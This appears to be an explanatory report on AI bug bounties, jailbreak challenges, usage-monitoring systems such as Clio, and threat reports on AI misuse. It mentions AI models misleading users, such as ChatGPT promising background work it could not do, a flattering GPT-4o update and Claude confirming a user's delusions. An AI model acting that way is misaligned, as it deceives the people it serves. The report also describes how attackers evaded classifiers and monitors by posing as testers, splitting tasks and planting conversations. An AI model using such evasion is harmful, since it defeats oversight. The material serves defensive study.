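A company that opens a bounty first publishes its scope, which lists the products researchers may attack, the methods they may use and the kinds of flaw that earn money. It usually promises not to take legal action against people who follow these rules. Researchers need that promise because breaking into a computer system without permission is a crime in many countries, even if the intruder only wants to warn the owner.

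Researchers typically send their reports through a platform such as HackerOne or Bugcrowd. The company's staff then triage each report, checking whether the flaw is real, new and serious. If it is, they fix it and pay the researcher. For ordinary software, they usually also publish a description so users know to update.

Triage takes up much of the work. *From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) describes the process at curl, a free data-transfer program included in many other products. Stenberg leads its development. The project had received almost 600 reports in a little over six years. Someone on its seven-member security team answered within an hour on average, but assessing a report took from a few hours to several days and usually involved several people. Only a small fraction of the reports described a real vulnerability.

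### A break-in through a forum that was out of scope

On July 25, 2026, researchers at the security company Hacktron took over the ChatGPT accounts of several OpenAI employees and used them to reach OpenAI's internal code. They got in through OpenAI's public help forum, which runs on software from the company Discourse. *Hacking OpenAI* (rootxharsh, s1r1us and iamnoooob, 2026) gives an unusually precise timeline.

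The team began examining the forum software on July 23 and controlled the forum by early morning on July 25. It reported the problem to OpenAI a few hours later. That afternoon it proposed a harmless change to OpenAI's internal code, to prove how far its access went, and then stopped testing. OpenAI confirmed a fix roughly 14 hours after the report. Discourse had its own fix ready two days later and published a warning the day after that. OpenAI paid the researchers $6,500 on September 1, 38 days after the report.

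Fourteen hours is fast compared with the years regulators often took to withdraw a dangerous drug. OpenAI could move quickly because the researchers had proved the flaw was real and because it lay partly in a login system OpenAI controlled, so changing that system protected everyone at once.

However, OpenAI's rules excluded testing of the forum. When it paid the team, the company said the award was for the flaw on its own side, not for what the team had done to Discourse. The rules would not have stopped a criminal, but they prevented researchers who obeyed them from demonstrating the whole attack. OpenAI had a good reason for the exclusion, because it can't give strangers permission to attack another company's software. A contract can deal with this better than an open invitation. In November, OpenAI announced that it would work with Hacktron on this kind of connection, according to EconoTimes'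 *OpenAI Teams With Hacktron to Test Connections to Third-Party Services* (2026).

### Security flaws and model behaviour

The Hacktron finding was a conventional security flaw that gave someone access they should not have had. A model can also behave dangerously while every password and server works as intended, for example by explaining how to make a weapon.

OpenAI at first excluded such behaviour from its bug bounty. TechRadar's *OpenAI will give researchers up to 20k for finding security flaws* reported that, when the programme opened in 2023, OpenAI said "model safety issues do not fit well within a bug bounty program" because they are not separate bugs that engineers can fix directly. This reasoning has some merit, since a programmer can often correct a faulty line of code in an afternoon, but stopping a jailbreak may mean retraining a model or a classifier and then checking that it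 still answers harmless requests.

In an early, small-scale trial, OpenAI offered $20,000 in prizes for reports of bad behaviour by ChatGPT and received more than 1,500 submissions, according to *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). The prizes were credits for using OpenAI's models rather than cash, and they came to about $13 per submission. This shows that many people will look for faults for little reward, though we can't tell from the number of submissions how many were useful.

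The main programmes now have these terms:

| Programme | What it pays for | Highest reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI security bounty | Flaws that give access to systems, accounts or data | $30,000 for a critical flaw, $100,000 for an exceptional one, $172,000 with bonuses |
| OpenAI safety bounty | Hijacked agents, leaks of proprietary information, ways around account bans | $7,500 |
| OpenAI biology bounty | Universal jailbreaks on a fixed set of biology questions | $50,000 |
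| Anthropic model safety bounty | Universal jailbreaks that get past its classifiers | $25,000 in a 2025 round |

The security rewards date from November 2026. Pogorelec (2026), in *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*, reports that the midpoint of the reward range for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average. Researchers can earn bonuses for clear reports, repeated contributions and testing newly launched features. The bonus for testing new features could speed up discovery, because it directs researchers to the parts of a product that have had the least use. OpenAI also topped up bounties it had awarded in the previous 30 days, but Hacktron's was awarded too early to qualify.

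OpenAI opened the safety bounty in March 2026, and Quinn reported the $7,500 limit. The programme covers prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in a web page or email for somebody else's AI agent to read and follow. To qualify, an attack must work at least half the time. This threshold makes reports easy to check, but it excludes less reliable attacks that would do a lot of damage at scale. For example, an attack that works 10% of the time would not qualify, even though it would hijack 1,000 agents if 10,000 read the planted page.

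OpenAI now pays for reports of some safety problems that resemble bugs, though three years earlier it said that safety problems were not like bugs. Its safety bounty excludes jailbreaks, although the company runs private campaigns for some of them. OpenAI will consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly to harm and have "actionable, discrete remediation steps".

Some earlier programmes were broader, such as Twitter's bounty for finding bias in the software that cropped users' photographs. *FLARE-AI* (2026), a paper on how people report flaws in AI, mentions this bounty and notes that many current programmes concentrate on traditional security and leave out bias, unfairness and misinformation. A researcher who finds that a model gives worse medical advice to one group of patients may therefore have nowhere to claim a reward.

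### What the jailbreak challenges found

Anthropic has published the most informative results. It built Constitutional Classifiers, programs that check conversations for dangerous content, and trained them on artificial examples generated from a written list of what the model may and may not discuss. It then invited outsiders to get past the classifiers and obtain answers about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

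| | Challenge on the prototype | Public challenge, February 2025 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time open | Two months | February 3 to 10 |
| Participants | 183 | 339 |
| Effort | More than 3,000 hours | More than 300,000 chats |
| Forbidden questions | 10 | 8 |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | 1 |

HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams in the public challenge got answers to all eight questions, one of them with a single universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total. The first success took about a week at most, whereas Anthropic reports that the prototype had lasted two months.

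The later system was not necessarily weaker in general. The prototype had withstood attack partly because it also refused too many harmless requests for Anthropic to offer it to ordinary customers. Its result also left room for some successful attacks. By the rule of three, no successes among 183 people is compatible with a true success rate as high as 3/183, or about one person in 61. At that rate, we would expect five or six of the 339 people in the public challenge to succeed, so the one universal jailbreak found there is consistent with the first result.

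In a later post, Anthropic reports that the classifiers cut the success rate of jailbreak attempts from 86% to 4.4%. But an attacker can keep trying. If each attempt had an independent 4.4% chance of success, an attacker who made 16 attempts would have about a 51% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.956¹⁶). Real attempts are not independent, since a classifier that stops one attack will probably stop a similar one. Getting a single answer is much easier than finding a technique that works on every question, which is why the challenges focus on universal jailbreaks.

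OpenAI's biology challenges follow similar rules. For GPT-5, OpenAI offered $25,000 for one prompt that would make the model answer all ten of the challenge's questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answers with several jailbreaks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and limited the test to the desktop version of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. In July 2026 OpenAI turned the challenge into a permanent private programme and doubled the reward to $50,000.

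These announcements list rules and prizes but not results. If a company doubles a prize, outsiders cannot tell whether nobody had won it, somebody had won it too easily, or a success would now be more dangerous. Secrecy about the techniques is easier to defend, since experts consulted for *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) worried that bounties might teach people how to get around safeguards. But OpenAI could publish the number of participants, the hours they spent and the number of successes without revealing any prompts, as Anthropic has largely done.

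The same experts objected that bounties come after release, which may be too late for some critical risks. Most do, but in 2025 Anthropic offered up to $25,000 for universal jailbreaks of a safeguard system it had not yet released. Such a bounty can be part of a release gate, provided the company is willing to delay the release if someone finds such a jailbreak.

### Reports are cheap to write and expensive to check

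Fourteen flaws turned up within 24 hours of OpenAI opening its security bounty in 2023, according to *OpenAI will pay you to join its 'bug bounty program'* (Pringle, 2023). A company pays rewards only for success, but a bounty costs more than the rewards because the company also has to pay people to read the reports, and AI has made reports much easier to produce.

Curl stopped paying for reports at the end of January 2026, after its maintainers had spent a lot of time on false ones written with AI. It also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub then. Stenberg (2026), in *curl security moves again*, called the move to GitHub a mistake, and the project returned to HackerOne on March 1 without resuming payments.

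Stenberg (2026), in *ignore the slop*, wrote in October that poor AI reports had been "practically gone" since the spring, but that the project now faced a harder problem, a large volume of accurate ones. The project had received hundreds of reports within a few months, all involving AI to some extent. The end of payments may have discouraged some of the worst reports, and AI models were also improving. Many people kept searching without any prospect of a reward, which suggests that money had become less important than how easy AI had made the search.

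A small team can find it harder to keep up when bug reports become more accurate if it also gets more of them. Suppose, as an invented example, that each report takes three hours to assess. A team that gets 4 reports a week, 5% of them valid, spends 12 hours a week on assessment and has one real flaw to repair every five weeks. If it gets 40 reports a week and half are valid, it spends 120 hours on assessment and has 20 real flaws to repair every week, which is more than a small team can handle.

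From October 26, curl asked researchers to report flaws of low or medium severity in public, where more people could help with them. Stenberg (2026) says in *Do minor curl vulnerabilities in the open* that more than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. The policy gives attackers slightly longer to exploit a minor flaw before users receive the fix. Stenberg accepts this because the maintainers are overloaded and many of the new reports concern strange combinations of settings that hardly anyone would use.

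Less than two weeks later, curl received an automated email from Anthropic listing 45 suspected vulnerabilities. Curl had signed up for a free service in which Anthropic scans important open-source software with AI. The scanner rated one of the 45 as medium severity and the rest as low (Stenberg 2026, *curl on OSS-Scanner*). In 2025 curl received three or four reports a week, so the email contained about three months' worth.

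Other organisations have reacted differently to the growing number of reports. Hale (2026) reports in *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports* that GitHub split its bounty into a public and a private scheme in July. OpenAI is doing more of the searching itself, and its *The defender’s window is closing* describes an internal effort in which more than 250 people used its latest models to find and fix flaws across the company.

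AI may eventually make it cheaper for a company to search for ordinary flaws itself than to pay bounties for them, since its staff can read all its code and repair a flaw as soon as they confirm it. But OpenAI raised its rewards in the same month that it announced another internal search, so it evidently expects outsiders to find flaws that its employees and models miss. The Hacktron finding supports that view, because the researchers used models made by Anthropic, a competitor, and followed a path through another company's software that OpenAI's rules had put out of scope.

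### One flaw can affect many companies

A bug bounty report goes to the company that pays for it, but other companies may have the same problem. Hacktron had to report to OpenAI and Discourse separately, through two platforms. The team later traced one of the faulty components to software used by Slack, Meta and GitHub. Similarly, a jailbreak that gets past one company's safeguards may also work on a competitor's model.

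In 2025 Longpre and colleagues proposed that AI developers share reports of flaws with one another. This would help most with weaknesses that several models have in common. Researchers would also not need to negotiate with each company separately, and smaller developers could learn of a jailbreak without running an expensive challenge of their own. But a working universal jailbreak becomes more dangerous as more people learn of it, so developers would need to decide who hears first and how long the others have to fix their models before anyone publishes the details.

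Progress since then has been limited. *FLARE-AI* noted in June 2026 that some reporting channels were still open only to invited researchers or excluded important kinds of flaw. OpenAI and Anthropic still run separate bounties. Companies have gone further with conventional software. In October, OpenAI published a five-stage plan for handling flaws that AI finds in other people's programs. *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026) reports that the plan lets the maintainers of each program decide who learns of a flaw first. A jailbreak that works on models from five competing companies has no single group of maintainers who could make that decision.

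### A weakness is not evidence of misuse

When a researcher finds a universal jailbreak, the company learns that its safeguard can fail, but not whether anyone else has found the same technique, how often they have used it or what they did with the answers. Before OpenAI repaired its login system, anyone who signed in to the forum could have lost control of their ChatGPT account. Hacktron's report proved this was possible, but only OpenAI's records could show whether it had already happened.

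Many dangerous uses involve no failure that a researcher could report. The scammers in Florida who sent a couple a picture of their missing puppy needed only an image generator that would draw an injured dog. The generator worked as intended, and the harm came from the lie sent with the picture. Similarly, doctors could legally prescribe both drugs in fen-phen, and patients did lose weight. A bounty for ways around the prescription rules would not have revealed the damage to patients' heart valves.

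Bounties also attract people with mixed motives. In September 2026 Anthropic described an intruder who had claimed bounties of $2,000 and $5,000 from companies the intruder had also extorted. Such a person can look like any other researcher to the staff handling the report, because the flaw is real and accurately described. Paying quickly gets the flaw repaired but doesn't show whether the sender has already copied the company's data. A company can reduce the risk of missing a theft by searching its logs for earlier use of the flaw before closing the case.

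Bounties can also help a company test how well it detects misuse, which Anthropic lists among the aims of its permanent programme. Participants make real attempts to get past the safeguards and can say afterwards what they tried and when. Anthropic can then check how many of the attempts its monitoring noticed and how long each detection took. Drug regulators rarely have such a benchmark. However, monitoring will probably catch a smaller share of real misuse than of bounty attempts, because a researcher trying to win a prize has little reason to hide from Anthropic, whereas a criminal may spread the work over several accounts or make each request look innocent.

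## What can an AI company learn by monitoring how its models are used?

AI companies have two main ways to search the records of how people use their models. Classifiers check each conversation for dangers the company has listed in advance, such as help with a weapon. Clustering groups large numbers of conversations by subject, so staff can notice uses that nobody thought to list.

A classifier can block an answer before the user sees it, but it usually judges each conversation separately. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which cheats advertisers with fake clicks. The company can't tell which from a single request, but ten thousand similar requests from a few accounts would strongly suggest a click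 farm.

### How Clio groups conversations

In December 2024 Anthropic published the first full account of a clustering system for a major AI assistant. The system, Clio, lets staff see what people use Claude for without reading their conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes the system's five steps. One of the paper's examples is a request for a social media caption for a video about marketing for small businesses.

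1. **Extracting attributes.** A program counts simple things, such as the number of messages. A small, cheap model reads the conversation and records the rest, including its language and a one-sentence summary of what the user wants. Here the summary is that the user wants a caption for a video about digital marketing.
2. **Grouping by meaning.** Another program turns each summary into a long list of numbers, chosen so that summaries with similar meanings get similar numbers. An algorithm called k-means then picks a set number of centres, assigns each summary to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its members and repeats until the groups settle. There can be thousands of groups.
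3. **Describing the groups.** A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each group and writes a title and a short description. The caption request falls into a group about writing captions on many topics.
4. **Building a hierarchy.** The model sorts small groups into broader ones. The caption group becomes part of social media content, which in turn becomes part of digital marketing.
5. **Exploring.** Staff browse the groups on a map or a tree. They can colour the map by how fast each group is growing, for example, or by how often Claude refused to help.

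Clio groups conversations by meaning, so it can bring together requests that express the same purpose in different words, which a search for fixed phrases would miss. It is also cheap to run. Tamkin and colleagues estimated that processing 100,000 conversations would cost $48.81, including $45 for the first step. At that price, a company with 100 million conversations a day could process each day's conversations for about $49,000. However, the estimate assumes conversations of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and a single request to an agent can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens.

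To test Clio's accuracy, its developers generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio assigned 94% of them to the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs, accuracy fell to 84%. The developers think this was partly because the models were reluctant to write about such topics and partly because some of the topics overlapped. The lower figure is the better guide to Clio's accuracy in safety work. In both tests, Clio had the list of correct topics for the final sorting, so the results don't show how often an analyst would notice a danger that nobody had listed in advance.

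### What Clio found, and what it cannot find

Anthropic used Clio to find a large group of conversations in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated spam operation, and Anthropic removed them. Staff found another network because its accounts all used the same complicated prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. They also ran Clio after Claude gained the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, and again before that year's US elections, because they expected new uses they could not predict.

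A company can also use Clio to check its classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had a Claude model rate how concerning each conversation was, and compared its ratings with the classifiers' flags for each group. The classifiers had flagged 60% of conversations in a group about writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, but only 31% in a group about unconstrained role-play on sensitive themes. They had also flagged many harmless conversations, including requests for help with a CV and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons monsters.

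These comparisons help find weak spots, but they do not give exact error rates. They treat another model's ratings as correct, although those ratings agreed well with human ratings on a sample of 200 conversations (a rank correlation of 0.84). A conversation the classifiers missed may also have done no harm, because Claude may have refused the request.

Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio is not useful for finding "a single example of extreme misuse". Suppose a company runs it on a random million of its 100 million daily conversations. A single conversation in which someone plans an attack has a 1% chance of being in the sample. If it is, k-means will put it in the nearest group, perhaps with 99 conversations about chemistry homework, and the model that describes the group may never read that conversation's summary. To find such a case, a company needs a method that examines every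 conversation.

### Why most alarms are false

A classifier can examine every conversation, but when dangerous ones are rare, even an accurate classifier produces mostly false alarms. Suppose 100 of 100 million daily conversations are dangerous, and the classifier catches 95% of those but wrongly flags 0.1% of harmless ones. Each day it would flag 95 dangerous conversations and about 100,000 harmless ones.

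| | Dangerous | Harmless |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All conversations | 100 | 99,999,900 |
| Flagged by the classifier | 95 | about 100,000 |
| Still flagged after a second check | 86 | about 1,000 |

Only about one in 1,050 flagged conversations is dangerous. If each took three minutes to read, the company would need more than 600 people working eight hours a day to find the 95 dangerous ones.

The share of alarms that are real is called precision, and the share of dangerous conversations that the classifier catches is called recall. If *p* is the share of all conversations that are dangerous, *r* is the recall and *f* is the share of harmless conversations wrongly flagged, then

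precision = *pr* / [*pr* + (1 − *p*)*f*]

Raising recall from 95% to 100% would add only five real alarms a day. To make half the alarms real, the company would have to cut the false-alarm rate from one in a thousand to about one in a million. It could do this by flagging only the most blatant cases, but it would then miss more of the less obvious ones. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) compares this trade-off to medical testing. If a disease affects one person in 10,000, even a very accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

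An attempted jailbreak is weak evidence that someone is dangerous, and curious users add to the false alarms. *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents* (2025), a British survey, found that about a quarter of the chatbot users in its sample had tried to get around a chatbot's safeguards. They mostly gave harmless reasons, such as entertainment or curiosity about the system's limits.

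### A second check and a longer view

A company can have a slower, more capable model read only the flagged conversations. In the table, this second check keeps 90% of the real alarms and 1% of the false ones. About one in 13 of the remaining alarms is then real, and seven people could read all of them in a working day. The second model is affordable even if it costs a hundred times as much per conversation, because it reads only one conversation in a thousand. But convincing fiction that misleads the first model may well mislead the second, so the real gain will probably be smaller.

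Combining flags from the same account can help even more. Suppose the same 100 million conversations come from 5 million accounts with 20 conversations each, and the 100 dangerous ones come from 20 of those accounts, five from each. The company reviews only accounts with at least three flags. There are 1,140 ways to choose three conversations from 20, so if false flags occur at random, the chance that an innocent account gets three is about 1,140 × 0.001³, or roughly one in 900,000. The company would review about six innocent accounts and nearly all of the 20 dangerous ones.

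In practice, false flags cluster among certain users, since a novelist working on a violent thriller or a security researcher may trigger the classifier every day. Waiting for a third flag also gives a dangerous user more time, and someone who asks only one dangerous question, or uses a new account for each, will never reach three. A company therefore needs to act on a single conversation if the possible harm is severe enough.

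Anthropic introduced a method for reading an account's history as well as counting its flags. In *hierarchical summarization*, which Sumers and colleagues described in February 2025, a model first summarizes each interaction in a few hundred tokens. It then reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually from one user, and writes a report on what the user seems to be doing. The report rates the possible harm and cites particular interactions. A reviewer who agrees that the report looks worrying reads the cited interactions and a random sample of others before deciding what to do.

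The method can also find some unlisted dangers, because the model is instructed to flag obvious harm even if it doesn't match any of the examples. When Anthropic used the method to monitor Claude's operation of computers, it flagged attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which the instructions had not specifically covered. Raters judged 96% of the summaries of single interactions accurate enough for deciding whether there was harm. The team had no comparable figure for the reports on whole accounts, which involve more inference.

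### Using unhappy users as a clue

OpenAI has developed another way to find problems nobody has listed, by looking at how users react. *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes how reasoning models search past ChatGPT conversations for users whose mood gets worse, assess whether ChatGPT did something wrong, and group the faults they find. In conversations where the user's mood worsened, ChatGPT was about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

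In one case, a user asked for a spreadsheet macro to delete some data, and ChatGPT supplied code that deleted entire rows without a backup. The request was ambiguous and the code worked, so a check of the answer alone could easily have missed the fault, which the user's angry reply revealed. The search also found that ChatGPT had promised to work on a task in the background, which it could not do, and the user had waited for hours.

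Deliberate misuse is harder to find this way, because a fraudster who gets what they want has no reason to be upset. The search did find one possible scam, in which a user wanted help asking somebody for a gift card. But the model flagged the conversation because the begging messages sounded distressed, and Sheahan calls the discovery "a fortunate catch".

Some harmful conversations please users. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) examined Claude conversations that might distort a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions, and found that users gave them a thumbs-up more often than average. OpenAI had the same problem in 2025 with an overly flattering update to GPT-4o. A company that investigates only conversations users disliked can therefore miss a chatbot that agrees with someone's delusions.

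### Estimating how common a harm is

Clustering can reveal a new kind of harm, but it counts cases poorly. Anthropic learned this again in 2026, when it let teams from Stanford, Oxford and METR study Claude conversations through Clio, which it had renamed Anthropic Insights. The teams wrote the questions, and Claude answered them for about 250,000 conversations per study (Anthropic, *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude*, 2026). The teams saw only the categories, so they could not check a surprising one against the conversations behind it.

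A badly worded question can make monitoring report problems that don't exist. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns that if researchers ask Claude what went wrong in each conversation, it will always find something. It may, for example, describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice". Anthropic withheld one set of results from the Oxford team because it suspected that a badly phrased question had made them misleading. Clustering the same data twice can also produce different clusters, so the company recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

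In October 2025, OpenAI used this kind of fixed definition to estimate how many ChatGPT users showed signs of a mental health crisis. The last column applies OpenAI's percentages to the 800 million weekly users ChatGPT had around that time.

| Sign in a user's conversations | Share of weekly users | Approximate number of people |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 |
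| Explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |
| Possible heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1,200,000 |

These numbers are large enough to justify a lot of work on how ChatGPT responds, but they do not show how many people it harmed. Many of these users would have been ill or suicidal anyway, and it may have helped some of them. The groups also overlap, so the rows can't be added together.

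Sharma and colleagues studied 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A small model first removed conversations that were clearly irrelevant, such as purely technical work, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe". About one conversation in 1,300 (0.076%) had severe potential to distort the user's view of reality, for example because Claude confirmed a belief that government agents were following the user. About one in 300 involved a severely vulnerable user. At 100 million conversations a day, these rates would mean about 76,000 conversations with severe potential for distortion and 300,000 with severely vulnerable users each day.

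The study also looked for reliance, where users had come to need Claude to function in daily life. In one pattern, users asked Claude over 50 to 100 exchanges to write romantic messages word for word, apparently sent them with few changes and came back for the next one. Some later regretted this, writing "it wasn't me". The more a user relied on Claude, the more often the conversation showed potential to distort beliefs or actions, though it is unclear from the data which caused the other.

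Rates of actual harm were lower. In 0.048% of conversations the user seemed to have adopted a distorted belief and acted on it, and in 0.018% the user had acted in a way that did not fit their own values. Sharma and colleagues think these figures are probably a lower bound, since someone who regrets following Claude's advice may never return to say so. The first model also discarded slightly more than 10% of the relevant conversations.

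But false alarms push the estimates in the other direction. Suppose the true rate of some harm is 0.05%, and a classifier catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 0.03% of harmless conversations. It will report a rate of 0.045% + 0.03% = 0.075%, half as high again as the truth. A company that knows both error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (reported rate − *f*) / (*r* − *f*)

This correction is difficult because *f* is so small. To tell 0.03% from 0.01%, people would have to check tens of thousands of harmless conversations. Sharma and colleagues report that more than 95% of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's. This is a lenient test on a four-level scale, because a rating of "mild" counts as agreement whether the human chose "none", "mild" or "moderate". So the estimates are good evidence of the rough size of the problem, but a difference between 0.05%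 and 0.08% may mean little.

Trends are also hard to interpret. Among conversations that users had chosen to rate, the share with moderate or severe potential for harm rose between late 2024 and late 2025, particularly after May 2025. The timing matches the release of two new Claude models, but a change in who gives feedback could also explain the rise. Anthropic published this finding in January 2026, about eight months after the steeper rise began. It already had the records, but researchers had to define the harm and write a classifier before they could see the trend.

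### Can monitoring protect privacy?

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so they may object to any analysis of what they write. About 10% of the raw conversations in an Anthropic test contained information that could identify a person or a small group. Clio has four layers of protection:

- The model that summarises conversations leaves out private details.
- Clio discards groups with too few conversations or accounts.
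- The model that describes each group also leaves out private details.
- Another model checks the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.

In the test of 5,000 conversations, the share with private information fell to about 1.5% after the first layer, and the final descriptions contained none. Anthropic says this kind of analysis covers only broad patterns and gives its employees no access to raw conversations.

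For safety investigations, Tamkin and colleagues report, Anthropic switches off the minimum group size and the final check, and lets a small number of authorised staff trace results back to accounts. This is necessary because staff can't close a spammer's account without knowing which account it is. The stronger privacy promise therefore applies only to research on general usage, while in safety work users' privacy depends on the rules about who may look and when.

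In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed that even Clio's full set of protections can fail. They ran their own copy of Clio on public conversations mixed with invented medical ones, and added conversations designed to make Clio reveal what a particular patient had written. An attacker who knew only the patient's age, gender and one symptom could recover the medical history in up to 65% of cases. The attack worked less often when Clio analysed more conversations at once.

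Anthropic considers such an attack possible but extremely difficult against the real system. An outsider would not know when a study was collecting data or what it was asking, and the planted conversations would have to be randomly sampled from a very large number. Before publishing the results of the 2026 studies, Anthropic gave a team at Imperial College London two weeks to identify users from them, and the team could not identify anyone. Annamalai and colleagues reply that this audit did not cover attackers who plant conversations. Outside researchers, or people they know, could also learn a study's design in advance. The two results are compatible, since the attack shows that the safeguards can fail under conditions that favour the attacker, and the audit shows that the published data are hard to exploit without planted conversations.

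Differential privacy would offer stronger protection. It is a mathematical guarantee that limits how much any one person's data can change the published result, usually by adding random noise. *Urania* (2025) presents a system similar to Clio that provides this guarantee and describes groups of conversations using only keywords that many conversations share. This suits research on common uses. But a result that hardly changes when one conversation is removed cannot reveal a single dangerous conversation, so a company would still need a separate system to find those.

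### Customers the company cannot monitor

The published studies mostly describe individual consumers. Anthropic excluded business customers from the results in the Clio paper and from the 2026 studies. Its safety staff do run Clio on some traffic from companies that build Claude into their own software. Other customers have *zero data retention* agreements, under which the AI company does not keep their prompts or the model's answers after processing them.

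A classifier can still check such a request as it arrives, but the company cannot compare it with earlier requests, so it loses the account history and the clusters. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that some serious risks become visible only across several interactions, for example when someone keeps testing the safeguards or presents an attack as routine research.

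In June 2026, Anthropic began requiring 30 days' retention of all traffic for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention*, the rule overrode existing zero-retention agreements. Anthropic said it would log any human access to the data and would not train on it. Retaining the data helps monitoring, but a hospital or bank may have promised its clients that no outside company will store their records.

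In August, OpenAI offered an alternative called Private Safety Processing, which Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's data-logging requirement. The content stays on the customer's computers or in storage that only the customer can unlock. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions and send OpenAI only the type and severity of a suspected problem.

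Anthropic planned to introduce its Enterprise Frontier Safeguards in phases from the autumn of 2026. The system lets customers keep the monitoring data in their own cloud storage. Until they can switch to it, Anthropic offers some customers zero data retention for internal business uses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* reports that alerts go to the customer and that nobody at Anthropic reads them.

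Alerting the customer works well if one employee of an honest firm is misusing the model, since the firm knows the employee and can investigate, but it achieves little if the firm itself is responsible. OpenAI receives a signal it can act on, but its staff can't read the conversation to check for a false alarm unless the customer shares it. Both arrangements also make it harder to discover new dangers. An alert that gives only a category can't identify a use that has no category yet, and staff who never see the content can't notice that many customers have the same unfamiliar problem.

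## How quickly have AI companies caught deliberate misuse?

Anthropic and OpenAI publish threat reports about people who used their models for hacking, fraud or propaganda. These reports are the best public evidence of how quickly usage monitoring catches people who are trying to hide. In the two cases with the clearest dates, Anthropic banned accounts within days or weeks of noticing them, but some thefts in the reports took only a few hours. The companies also rarely disclose when the misuse began, so outsiders usually can't tell how long it went unnoticed.

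### Six cases with fourteen gaps

The six cases below come from four reports and cover espionage, extortion, biology, a scam and two influence operations (covert attempts to sway public opinion). Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes attacks by a Chinese state-sponsored group on roughly 30 organisations. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), published on September 10, covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. OpenAI published *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) in February and *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) in June.

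| Case | First known activity | First detection | Ban | Publication | Who noticed first |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic: espionage against about 30 organisations | Not disclosed | Mid-September 2025 | Over the next ten days | November 2025 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: data theft and extortion by suspected affiliates of ShinyHunters, a criminal group | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | September 2026 | Not disclosed |
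| Anthropic: about 70 fake news websites | Mid-2025 | September 11, 2025 | Not disclosed | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic: a platform that gave virologists covert access to Claude | Not disclosed | May 2026 | May 2026 | September 2026 | Anthropic |
| OpenAI: fake law firms that defrauded victims of earlier scams | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | February 2026 | Not disclosed |
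| OpenAI: posts attacking US technology and tariff policy | Late 2025 | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | June 2026 | Not disclosed |

Every case has a publication date, but 14 of the other 24 entries are "not disclosed". The start date and the ban date are each missing in four cases, and the date of first detection and who noticed first are each missing in three. No case has all three dates for the start, first detection and ban, so nobody outside the companies can calculate the full delay for any of them. Onakpoya and colleagues could calculate the equivalent delay for 462 withdrawn drugs because the launch, first report and withdrawal were all publicly recorded.

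Some of the dates in the table are also imprecise. "Late 2025" refers to linked accounts on X, and the ChatGPT accounts may be older. Anthropic writes that it detected signs of coordination among the fake news sites on September 11, 2025, when they published almost identical articles within three minutes of each other. It may have noticed this that day or found the signs later.

### From detection to ban

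The espionage group told Claude that it worked for security firms and was testing their defences. It also split the attack into tasks that each looked legitimate on their own. Anthropic eventually detected the sustained activity, but acknowledges that the deception had worked "for long enough to launch their campaign". It doesn't disclose how long that was. MITRE ATT&CK, a public database of hacking techniques and campaigns, dates the campaign to September 2025, which would mean that Anthropic caught it within about two weeks. However, the entry may just repeat the month Anthropic detected it.

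Anthropic then spent ten days working out how far the operation reached. It banned accounts as it identified them and notified affected organisations. By comparison, fen-phen stayed on sale for 69 days after the first public warning. Anthropic could respond faster partly because an AI company can close an account without waiting for a regulator. But the attackers worked faster than the investigation did. In one example, Claude took one to four hours to find and exploit a weakness, and a human spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. A handful of the intrusions succeeded.

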